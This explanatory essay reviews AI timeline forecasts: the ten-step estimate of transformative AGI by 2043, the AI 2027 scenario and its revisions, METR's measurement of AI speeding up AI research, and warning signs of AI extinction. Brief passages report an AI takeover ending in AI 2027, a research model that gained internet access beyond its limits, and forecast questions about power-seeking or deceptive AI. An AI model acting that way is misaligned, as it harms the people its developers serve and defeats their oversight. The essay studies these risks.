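The second step concerns how long an AI, once invented, would need to learn people's jobs. DeepMind's program AlphaZero became superhuman at Go by playing against itself, because a computer can simulate the game perfectly and tell at once who has won. A computer can do neither for driving. Simulated roads differ from real ones and learning from real crashes is expensive, so companies had to send out fleets of cars with human supervisors. In the discussion under the EA Forum post *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, Sanders wrote that he struggled to imagine an AI becoming the world's best swimming instructor by practising on many children at once.

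Critics answered that AI systems can learn in parallel. One estimated that existing methods need about 10,000 consecutive rounds of practice, with a huge number of copies practising in each. At an hour per round, that would take 14 months. Another critic pointed out that medical students spend years learning what a senior doctor already knows, while a company can copy a trained AI as often as it likes. Sanders replied that parallel practice is less useful when each attempt has to build on the results of the last one, as when a chief executive develops relationships with customers and suppliers.

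He also explained that this step depends on when the first one happens. If the algorithms had existed in 2023, slow learning would not have mattered, but algorithms invented in 2038 would leave only a few years for training. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the algorithms are equally likely to arrive at any time in the twenty years from 2023 to 2043, and that training then takes 12 years. Only arrivals in the first eight years leave enough time, so the step has a probability of 40%. If training takes two years, the probability is 90%.

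### Running it for $25 an hour

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the human brain does the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ computer operations a second, or about a million for each synapse, the connection between two nerve cells. They gave a probability distribution for how much computation an early AGI would need compared with the brain. For each amount, they estimated the chance that hardware would be cheap enough by 2043, then combined the results using the law of total probability.

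If a chip that does 10¹⁵ operations a second rents for $2 an hour, matching the lower brain figure takes 100,000 chips and costs $200,000 an hour, which is 8,000 times too much. At the higher figure, the cost is 80,000 times too high. If chips delivered 100 times more computation per dollar, the cost would still be 80 to 800 times too high, so the rest of the saving would have to come from AI that needs far less computation than the brain figures.

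One reader who tried the paper's online calculator found that the result depended surprisingly heavily on one input, the chance that AGI would need less than a thousandth of the brain's computation. Another reader understood the paper to put this chance at about 20%. Most of the 16% therefore seems to rest on a single judgement, for which there was little direct evidence.

That second reader tested the judgement against driving. If driving uses a tenth of the brain, a computer with a thousandth of the brain's capacity should need about 10¹⁶ operations a second to drive. The computers in self-driving cars managed about 10¹⁴, so on the paper's assumptions it should have been astonishing that the cars worked at all. Sanders called this an excellent argument but was reluctant to change his estimate much. He thought driving might use only 1% of the brain, and the cars of 2023 still generalised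 poorly to unfamiliar places.

He also said he could easily be persuaded to lower the brain figure somewhat. Lowering it by a factor of 10 to 100 would add 10 to 20 percentage points to this step's probability and raise the total to between 0.65% and 0.9%.

### Whether the steps are conditional and required

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about the multiple-stage fallacy but believed they had avoided it. They assumed almost nothing about how the AI would work, except that it would run on semiconductor chips, so that their steps would cover as many routes as possible. They gave chip and power production a 46% probability because they were assuming a world on its way to transformative AGI. Without that assumption, their figure would have been much lower.

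The paper conditions later steps on earlier ones, but not completely. Its estimate of the risk from war depends largely on Taiwan, where one company, TSMC, made all the most advanced AI chips. But the eighth step, avoiding derailment by war, assumes that the fifth, a massive increase in chip production, has already happened. One reader argued that Taiwan would matter far less after such an increase. Sanders called this a great criticism and accepted that he and Allyn-Feuer might have relied too much on the present distribution of factories. Correcting this would change the forecast little, because even if all five derailments were impossible, the probabilities of the first five steps would still multiply to only 1.1%.

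Double counting in those five steps matters more. Sanders explained that the 60% for algorithms was the chance of AI that could learn nearly any human task with "realistic amounts of time and compute". The second step also covers time and the third also covers compute, so some of the same doubts may have lowered the product twice.

Progress on one step can also make up for a shortfall on another, as when better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed or abundant chips compensate for inefficient algorithms. The critic who raised the driving example compared the list to a sum of five independent quantities, each equally likely to be above or below its average. The chance that all five are above average is 1 in 32, but the chance that their total is above average is 1 in 2. Sanders replied that the probabilities in the essay were conditional. The critic answered that this doesn't help,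 because the argument still requires every quantity to be high when only the total matters. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed for part of this trade-off by considering many levels of computation in the third step, but not across the whole list.

Another critic objected that the list includes five kinds of bad luck but no good luck. He added three events that could speed progress up enough to meet the deadline: an international race, an expensive superintelligence that makes the missing breakthroughs, and an economic boom that pours money into AI. If each has a 5% chance, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%, which raises the total from 0.4% to about 14%. If each has a 1% chance, the total is about 3%. The 5% may be too high, since under the paper's estimates most worlds would miss the deadline by a long way. But Sanders accepted that including such events was "very reasonable"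 and would give much higher numbers.

Sanders thought the biggest disagreement was about how much early AI would speed up its own development. He doubted that human-level AI at human cost would change much at first, because millions of clever people already exist and AI companies don't hire them. If research output is proportional to the square root of labour and to the square root of equipment, quadrupling the labour only doubles the output. His critic replied that such an AI could work day and night, switch fields and pass what it learned to other copies. If the critic is right, success at the first step makes most of the later steps much more likely than the list's probabilities imply.

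### A higher bar than danger requires

The contest's organisers wrote that they were mainly interested in the potential existential threat from advanced AI. One reader argued that AI could pose such a threat even if it cost more than $25 an hour to run and had no robots. Removing those two steps raises the paper's overall probability to 4%, and also removing the growth in chips and power raises it to 9%. An AI that cost $1,000 an hour and could not do physical work might still be capable enough for Carlsmith's argument to apply.

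Sanders said he would have given higher probabilities for a less demanding definition, such as AI as smart as humans, and that he considered AI safety important and neglected. The 0.4% is therefore a poor upper limit on the risk from AI by 2043, even if one accepts every number in the list.

Another critic preferred to leave out the regulation step when discussing AI risk, because he usually wanted to describe what would happen if people did nothing.

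### The steps at the end of 2026

Three and a half of the twenty years have passed, and the software steps have the most evidence so far. In 2023 Sanders thought the human brain's main advantage over AI was its ability to generalise from a few examples. The reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 measures something close to this by putting AI in unfamiliar games without instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) reported that at launch humans could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard test setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026).

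Costs have fallen far below $25 an hour for some expert work. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026) tested an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, on 50 research calculations in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert up to a day. The model got 49 right at an average cost of under $3 each, which would pay for about seven minutes of human work at $25 an hour. With the chip in the earlier example, $3 buys about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations. By the ten-step argument's lower estimate, a human brain does that many in a twentieth of a second. The brain estimate is clearly a bad guide to the cost of this kind of work, as the critics had argued, but the third step covers every kind of work.

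The evidence from driving is more mixed. Sanders said in 2023 that he roughly expected robotaxis all over the United States by 2030. He would lower his forecast for AGI if the cars had trouble with rare situations, and raise it a lot if they quickly learned to drive in new areas with new rules. Fortune (November 2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, reported that Waymo's driverless cars give more than half a million rides a week. Waymo found that over 270 million miles they were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The same month, California barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. The cars are safer than people on ordinary trips, but they have had far more practice than any human driver and still fail in some unusual situations.

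Waymo's cars are also robots, but they do only one job. Sanders argued that robot bodies were not ready in 2023 because hardly any company was paying people to operate robots over the internet, even though many would gladly do it for $1 an hour. If that kind of work became common, it would show that the bodies were good enough before the AI was.

The economist Jason Furman wrote in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that data centre construction is set to be among the largest peacetime investment booms in American history. Whether the boom is large enough depends on the third step. Replacing a billion workers would take a trillion of the chips in the earlier example if matching each worker takes 10¹⁸ operations a second, but only a billion if it takes 10¹⁵.

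Regulation has not stopped progress so far. The European Union has even postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). AI itself has caused a short delay. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access (*Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI, November 2026).

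In the table below, "on course" means progress at the recent pace would plausibly complete the step by 2043, and "behind" means progress would have to speed up markedly to complete it by then.

| Step | Authors' probability | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Algorithms | 60% | On course |
| 2. Learning speed | 40% | On course for work on a computer, behind for physical work |
| 3. Cost under $25 an hour | 16% | On course for work on a computer, not yet testable for the rest |
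| 4. Robots | 60% | Behind |
| 5. Chips and power | 46% | On course, if AI needs far less computation than the brain figure |
| 6. No derailment by regulation | 70% | Not yet testable |
| 7. No delay caused by AI | 90% | Not yet testable; one short pause so far |
| 8. No derailment by war | 70% | Not yet testable |
| 9. No derailment by a pandemic | 90% | Not yet testable |
| 10. No derailment by a depression | 95% | Not yet testable |

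The last five steps are hard to test because the first few years were likely to pass without a derailment anyway. The paper's estimates imply a 62% chance of at least one derailment over twenty years. If that risk is spread evenly, the chance of getting through the first three and a half years without one was 84%. Getting through them raises the chance of avoiding all five derailments until 2043 from 38% to only 45%.

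If the three software steps are set to 100% and the authors' other estimates are kept, the probability of transformative AGI by 2043 is 10.4%, 26 times their original answer. This is probably still too low by their own reasoning, because Sanders said that wars and other disruptions matter much less if AGI arrives early and leaves time to recover.

### What the deadline leaves undecided

Much of the essay's pessimism concerns the date. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave transformative AGI a 41% chance by 2100. When a reader asked about 2053, Sanders guessed 3%, seven times the figure for 2043, because ten more years would allow time to build factories, collect training data and recover from setbacks. If transformative AGI arrived in 2046, the forecast for 2043 would have been correct, but anyone who had used it as a reason not to prepare would have been unprepared only three years after that date.

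The outcome in 2043 will also be much stronger evidence about the forecast if transformative AGI arrives than if it doesn't. Suppose someone today thinks the paper's forecast of 0.4% and a rival forecast of 30% are equally likely to be right. If transformative AGI arrives by the deadline, the probability that the paper's forecast was right falls to about 1%. If it doesn't, that probability rises only to 59%, because the rival forecast also implied that it probably wouldn't arrive.

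## The AI 2027 milestones to superintelligence

The ten-step estimate for 2043 gave the probability of meeting a single deadline. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known list that gives each event its own date. It is a story about a fictional AI company, OpenBrain, whose AI becomes a superhuman programmer in March 2027, takes over the company's research and develops into superintelligence by the end of that year.

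The story has a "race" ending, in which AI systems take control and wipe out humanity, and a "slowdown" ending, in which people survive. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that misaligned AI could move against people as early as 2030, after automating enough of the economy to survive without humans. If AI were aligned, he expected power to pass to a small group of technology magnates and US officials. The scenario includes no probability for either ending, so even a perfect forecast of its milestones would not determine the chance of extinction.

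### What the milestones mean

The table defines the milestones in order of difficulty. In late 2025, the forecasters replaced "superhuman coder" with "automated coder", which is somewhat easier to reach.

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | An AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman coder | With 5% of its computing power, the company can run 30 AI agents for every human research engineer, each doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer |
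| Superhuman AI researcher | The company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks |

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) presents two models of when the superhuman coder would arrive. Both assume that no war, pandemic, regulation or supply crisis delays it. Most of these are separate steps in the ten-step argument, which is one reason its forecast is so different from those of the two models.

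### Extending the trend in task length

The first model uses the 80% time horizon, a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. An AI's 80% time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In March 2025 the best public AI model had a horizon of 15 minutes, and Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that horizons were doubling every 4.5 months.

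Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about ten years of work, though his 80% range ran from one month to 1,200 years. Going from 15 minutes to ten working years (20,000 hours) takes about 16.3 doublings, and how long they take depends on whether they speed up.

| Each doubling takes | Lifland's probability | Time needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same time as the last | 45% | 73 months | April 2031 |
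| 10% less time | 45% | 37 months | April 2028 |
| 10% more time | 10% | 168 months | Early 2039 |

Jurkovic thought a horizon of six weeks would be enough. Reaching it would take only ten doublings, which would end in December 2028 at a steady pace or August 2027 at an accelerating one.

These dates come from single values. The published model drew thousands of random values from the ranges, added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one month because companies have better models than they release. Lifland's median was August 2027, earlier than any date in the table, mainly because of the model's assumption that AI would speed up its own development.

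### Adding up the gaps

The second model starts from RE-Bench, a set of realistic AI research tasks with automatic scoring. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores and projected that AI would match the best humans on these tasks in 2026. They then listed what such an AI would still lack and estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made its own estimates.

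| Gap | Lifland's median (80% range), months | FutureSearch's median, months |
|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 (2–144) | 12.7 |
| Larger bodies of code | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 |
| Vague instructions and no ready-made tests | 6 (0.8–45) | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 2.4 |
| Speed and cost | 6.9 (1–48) | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 (1–30) | 14.7 |
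| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 74.6 |

The waiting times can be added because each milestone includes the previous one and is harder, but adding their medians can give too short a total. Suppose two steps are each equally likely to take 2, 6 or 18 months. Each has a median of 6 months, but if they are independent, the median of their total is 20 months, not 12, because one long delay makes the total long even when the other step is short. If a shared cause makes both steps take equally long, the median total is 12 months. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed some correlation between the gaps, so their simulation falls between these two cases.

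The residual category, "Anything else," accounts for 5.5 months, or 13% of Lifland's total. One objection in *Comments on AI 2027* was that people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires, so they keep finding new gaps after AI has closed the old ones. If that is right, 5.5 months is too little. The reply was that earlier benchmarks had been much further from the real work.

### How AI speeds up its own development

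Lifland estimated that a superhuman coder would make algorithms improve 8.5 times as fast. Because he and Jurkovic attributed half of AI progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power, overall progress would be 0.5 × 8.5 + 0.5, or 4.75 times as fast. The speed-up builds gradually, so the second half of the gaps takes less time than the first.

A programming mistake exaggerated this effect. If AI multiplies the speed of algorithmic progress by 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the end, the multiplier halfway through should be 1.87, but the code used 3.06. Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed the error in December 2025 and estimated that it had made the median about nine months too early. Checking the listed assumptions could not have revealed the error, because it was in the code.

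| Superhuman coder: median (80% range) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-length model | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2027 (2025–2033) | – |
| Gaps model | 2028 (2025–after 2050) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2032 (2026–after 2050) |
| Overall judgement | 2030 (2026–after 2050) | 2028 (2026–2040) | 2033 (2027–after 2050) |

The forecasters' overall judgements all give later dates than their models do, because the forecasters allowed for delays the models left out. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, which explains FutureSearch's later dates, warns that forecasting with a model makes it hard to consider every factor.

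### Why tell one story about 2027

Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster, was 2027 when he started writing and 2028 by publication. Alexander said the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. The most likely year can come well before the median when very long delays are possible.

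Kokotajlo and colleagues called predicting superhuman AI "an impossible task" but thought it worth trying, just as armies play out wars that may never happen. Writing out the whole sequence made them notice questions and connections they had missed. They also wanted claims specific enough for people to check years later. An earlier scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 correctly predicted AI systems that reason step by step, export controls on AI chips and $100 million training runs. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland acknowledged that a detailed forecast is less likely to be true than a vague one.

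Readers may overestimate how likely a detailed scenario is. If a scenario adds six details to its main forecast and each has a 70% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all six are right is only about 12%. Yet the details make the scenario easier to imagine, which tends to make it seem more probable.

The way the scenario was written could also make its timeline too short. The team wrote one period, asked what would come next, and continued to the end. One reader objected that always choosing the most likely next event underestimates the total time. Suppose each of five stages takes one month with probability 40%, two months with probability 30%, and three months with probability 30%. One month is the most likely duration for each stage, but the chance that all five take one month is only about 1%, and the most likely total is nine months. Kokotajlo and colleagues rewrote the scenario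 several times and checked it against their models, which may have reduced this bias.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025 titotal published a long critique of the two timeline models. One target was the curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, then even infinitely many doublings take only

4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

so AI could do tasks of any length by December 2028. The starting point hardly matters. If AI could manage only 15-second tasks in March 2025, instead of 15-minute ones, Lifland's ten-year horizon would arrive less than four months later. At a steady pace the same change would cost 27 months. The forecast on this curve therefore comes mostly from its assumed shape.

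Lifland and Jurkovic considered an accelerating curve because horizons had doubled every 3.5 months since 2024, compared with every seven months over the whole period from 2019. They also thought that, for people, going from one-month to two-month projects is a smaller jump in difficulty than going from one day to two. But titotal argued that the curve fitted the earlier data poorly, and that several other curves fitted the few data points about as well while giving very different dates. The RE-Bench curve had a similar problem because it required a guess about the highest possible score.

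The forecasters replied that guessing the maximum was better than not fitting a curve. They agreed that a graph they had shared on social media did not show a typical model run and that RE-Bench perhaps did not belong in the model, and they dropped one of their arguments for accelerating growth.

Lifland had already changed the models in May, after comments from another critic. Acceleration became more likely as horizons grew, and he argued that anyone who started from a much shorter horizon should also think acceleration less likely. Together the May changes moved his medians to February 2029 and March 2030, delays of 18 and 15 months. In the task-length model, 13 months of the delay came from one decision, to model the diminishing returns to research more realistically, which involved no new evidence about AI.

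### The revised dates

The group, now called the AI Futures Project, released a new model in December 2025 and has updated its forecasts several times since.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
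| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | – |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

A single date in a headline doesn't show how uncertain the AI 2027 forecast is. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported the December revision as a retreat from 2027, although the forecasters' medians had been later than 2027 from the start.

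Three months later the dates moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributed this partly to faster growth in time horizons. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. If time horizons double every four months, that change alone makes the date about six months earlier.

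Nobody knows what horizon would be enough, so *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added other methods. Their preferred method uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which is about 4.2 doublings and takes 21 months, until May 2028. Starting from an uplift of 4, the average reported by Anthropic's staff, gives autumn 2027. Starting from 1.04, which Kokotajlo considered roughly the lowest plausible figure, gives spring 2030.

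The revenue and time-horizon methods gave dates similar to those from the uplift method, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the same people had chosen the inputs for all three methods. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that its members might have unconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed their existing views, though they had mostly avoided looking at the results as they chose.

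### How the early predictions did

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's numbers with events.

| Quantity | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

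They concluded that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and most of the descriptive predictions had held up. For example, AI agents that could book trips and order goods appeared in 2025 but did not become popular, while coding agents did. An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found that the predictions for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September.

Lifland and Kokotajlo got 65% by giving each category of prediction equal weight. Giving each individual prediction equal weight raises the figure to 75%. A critic noted that AI's speed-up of research, on which the rest of the scenario depends, was at only 17% of the predicted level. Time horizons grew 104% as fast as on a typical path through the original model but 66% as fast as in the mistaken graph, so the error titotal had noticed made the forecast look worse when it was scored.

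By August 2026 the group estimated that overall progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. It thought the section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", had been very accurate and the next one, "China Wakes Up", less accurate. The scenario had China merging its AI projects into one national effort, but there was no sign of that. It also had Chinese models about six months behind, which was close to the seven months estimated in one analysis.

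### Measuring AI's role in AI research

The scenario's later dates depend on AI speeding up AI research, and until recently there was little direct evidence of how much it does. After studying this at Anthropic for 11 weeks in 2026, METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that computing power did not explain the change and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

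The estimate is uncertain. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give results from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including other companies' models lowers the central figure to 1.4. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of what METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

Even a doubling would require researchers to work much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasoned that if computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast. Researchers must then work four to nine times as fast if research output rises with the square root of labour, which Sanders also assumed in the debate over the ten-step argument. The required speedup may be ten times, because new ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff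 put the figure at about 12.

METR's findings were the main reason for the November forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, a level the scenario placed five months later. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and give a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028, assuming nobody deliberately slows development.

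In one method, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures in which AI was providing a speed-up of about 1.7 in November 2026. The median date in those runs was February 2027. Conditioning on the speed-up in this way is sound if the model is right, but the probability of a speed-up that large was less than 4% even in the model's most aggressive version, from August, so the observation is also evidence that the model is wrong. They looked for the fault but could not identify it with confidence. Simpler extrapolations, which don't depend on the full model, gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

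### Meeting a milestone in letter but not in substance

OpenAI aimed to build an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and announced that month, in *Research acceleration*, that it had succeeded. It defined an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. In November OpenAI reported that its agents finished, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code for running models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). OpenAI may have met its own definition, but an employer would expect a human intern who could handle tasks lasting several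 days to succeed more often at tasks lasting a few hours.

Time horizons have the same weakness, because they depend on which tasks are measured. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check automatically than on METR's tests, and a third to a half as long on typical work inside AI companies. An AI with a ten-hour horizon on METR's tests might have a 200-hour horizon on the easily checked tasks and only a three-to-five-hour horizon on the company work. The choice of tasks could change the date when a forecaster declares a milestone reached by years.

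More precise wording does not fully solve this. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and 20 of them considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. One interviewee, a forecaster, said that the more concrete thresholds for government action are, the "more decoupled" they become from the danger.

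Field and colleagues also asked what would change the researchers' minds about how AI research would be automated. Eight mentioned coding, and one of them suggested AI writing 10,000 lines of code without a mistake. Another wanted to see AI complete 40-hour tasks, which he thought might take five more doublings of task length. At one doubling every four months, that would take 20 months. Five named demonstrations such as a new algorithm or a model that AI had trained on its own. Others would watch for companies that no longer needed researchers, or that kept their best models to themselves.

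Fifteen of the 25 researchers distinguished between doing research and choosing what to study, and many expected the choosing to be harder for AI. Those at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics were more likely to see major obstacles. A milestone that tests only coding would not settle that disagreement.

One interviewee said to look for AI that made AI researchers ten times as productive. A year later, Anthropic's staff were reporting larger gains than that, but self-reports are weak evidence. A staff survey in April 2026 gave an average productivity multiplier of 4 for coding, but Kokotajlo thought the true figure was about 2. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Ho, 2026) proposes a new way for Epoch AI, a research group, to track the automation of AI R&D. It is named after O\*NET, the US government's database of the tasks in each occupation. Tracking many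 tasks separately would make it harder to mistake one impressive result for automation of the whole job.

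## Milestones chosen as warning signs of AI extinction

The milestones in *AI 2027* measure how capable AI is becoming. Other researchers have looked for indicators that an AI catastrophe is becoming more or less likely. The most useful indicators would appear early enough for people to act and would greatly change forecasters' estimates of the risk.

Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone called early signs of major AI progress "canaries", after the birds that warned miners of bad air. In *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020) and *Artificial Canaries* (2021), they proposed that experts list the milestones on the way to some form of advanced AI, then draw arrows from each milestone to the later ones it would help bring about. A milestone with many outgoing arrows is a canary, because reaching it would speed up progress toward many others. The map shows forecasters which milestones to watch,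 but without probabilities they can't use it to work out how far to revise an estimate.

### From interviews to questions

Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to quantify warning signs of AI extinction. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes how the institute interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees first estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then named events, each at least 10% likely, that would change this estimate a lot, usually in three stages between 2030 and 2070. The result is a conditional tree, a simple Bayesian network in which each event multiplies the risk by some factor. Its links need not be causal, unlike the arrows in Cremer and Whittlestone's maps.

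The institute's staff turned the answers into 75 questions, most with detailed criteria for resolving them. For instance, one interviewee wanted to know whether anyone had built an AI that was advanced, able to plan and strategically aware, as Carlsmith defines these properties. The staff's version resolves as "yes" if Carlsmith says by 2030 that he is at least 90% confident that such a system exists.

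Some of the meaning was lost between the interviews and the final questions. Another interviewee feared that AI would lock many people out of some important part of life, as a government watchlist can, and that the response would be inadequate. The final question lists five ways people could be locked out by 2030, such as AI systems keeping 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, but it omits the response. Some of the events that would count as a "yes" are also undramatic, such as AI filters blocking lawful parts of the internet for a tenth of a country's people for three months.

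Eight superforecasters who were sceptical of the risk, with an average estimate of 0.25%, then rated the questions. After a quick first round to narrow the list, they spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question. They ultimately rated 13 questions from the interviews and, for comparison, 10 popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Eleven experts, whose average estimate was 17%, each rated a few of the same questions.

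### What an answer is worth

McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their belief. Let U be extinction from AI by 2100 and c the possible warning sign. The value of information is

P(c) × D(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U | not c), P(U))

where D measures the distance between a new probability q and an old one p:

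D(q, p) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

D is zero if the forecaster's probability stays the same, and grows as the new probability moves away from the old one. The most anyone could learn is whether U will happen, which is worth

−p × log(p) − (1 − p) × log(1 − p)

McCaslin and colleagues reported each question's value as a percentage of this maximum, so they could compare people who started with very different estimates.

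One superforecaster put the risk of extinction at 0.1% and the chance of the lockout event by 2030 at 0.5%. If it happened, this person would raise the risk to 10%. By the law of total probability, the risk if it does not happen must be about 0.05%. With natural logarithms, the value of the question is

0.005 × 0.367 + 0.995 × 0.00015 = 0.0020

For someone whose starting estimate of the risk is 0.1%, a question can be worth at most 0.0079, so this one is worth about 25% of the maximum. If someone with the same starting estimate gave the event a 16% chance but would only double their estimate of the risk if it happened, the question would be worth only 1% of the maximum, even though the event would be 32 times as likely.

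A forecaster's answers also have to be consistent. Someone who puts extinction at 0.1% can't give an event a 16% chance and put the risk of extinction at 10% if it happens, because those two numbers imply a total risk of at least 1.6%. The superforecasters often made this mistake at first and were asked to revise such answers. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, prefers to treat such inconsistencies as information. If a forecaster starts at 10% and their answers about one event imply 13%, thinking about the event has helped them find out what they believe.

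### Which warning signs scored best

The table shows the average chance each group gave an event and the average value of the question as a share of the maximum.

| Event and deadline | Superforecasters: chance | Superforecasters: value | Experts: chance | Experts: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the response barely lowers the risk of a repeat (2050) | 6% | 6.34% | – | – |
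| AI locks many people out of money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs (2030) | 16% | 3.55% | 37% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years (2030) | 33% | 1.68% | 17% | 0.64% |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI after it seeks power (2050) | 38% | 1.59% | 54% | 3.00% |
| Experts think an extinction-level pathogen is possible and will be cheap to make (2030) | 39% | 1.37% | 25% | 0.18% |
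| A leading company's AI behaves deceptively (2030) | 32% | 0.98% | 66% | 0.85% |
| AI spending is high, alignment looks hard and politicians pay little attention (2070) | 38% | 0.54% | 19% | 10.19% |
| No aligned artificial general intelligence exists (2070) | 34% | 0.37% | 46% | 14.71% |

Among the superforecasters, nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than every question from the forecasting sites. The highest-scoring forecasting-site question, on whether OpenAI would announce by mid-2027 that it had solved the main problems of aligning superintelligence, scored 0.28%. Interview questions with answers due by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as forecasting-site questions (p = .025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is a fairly easy test for the interview questions, because people on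 forecasting sites mostly choose questions that interest them for their own sake.

The top scores depend heavily on single answers. The lockout question averaged 3.55% across eight people, but the superforecaster in the example was at 25% and the other seven averaged about 0.5%. No forecaster could consistently hold both of the group's average views about this event, which were that it had a 16% chance of happening and would multiply the risk of extinction by 13. Since 0.16 × 13 is more than 2, a person who held both views would think extinction following the event was more than twice as likely as extinction overall.

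An event with a high score may still come too late to be a useful warning. The superforecasters' best question, for example, requires a million deaths. They tended to prefer questions about visible harm, while the experts found questions about alignment more informative. The experts also expected to learn much more from the later questions, which averaged 5.9% of the maximum score, than from those due by 2030, which averaged 0.63%.

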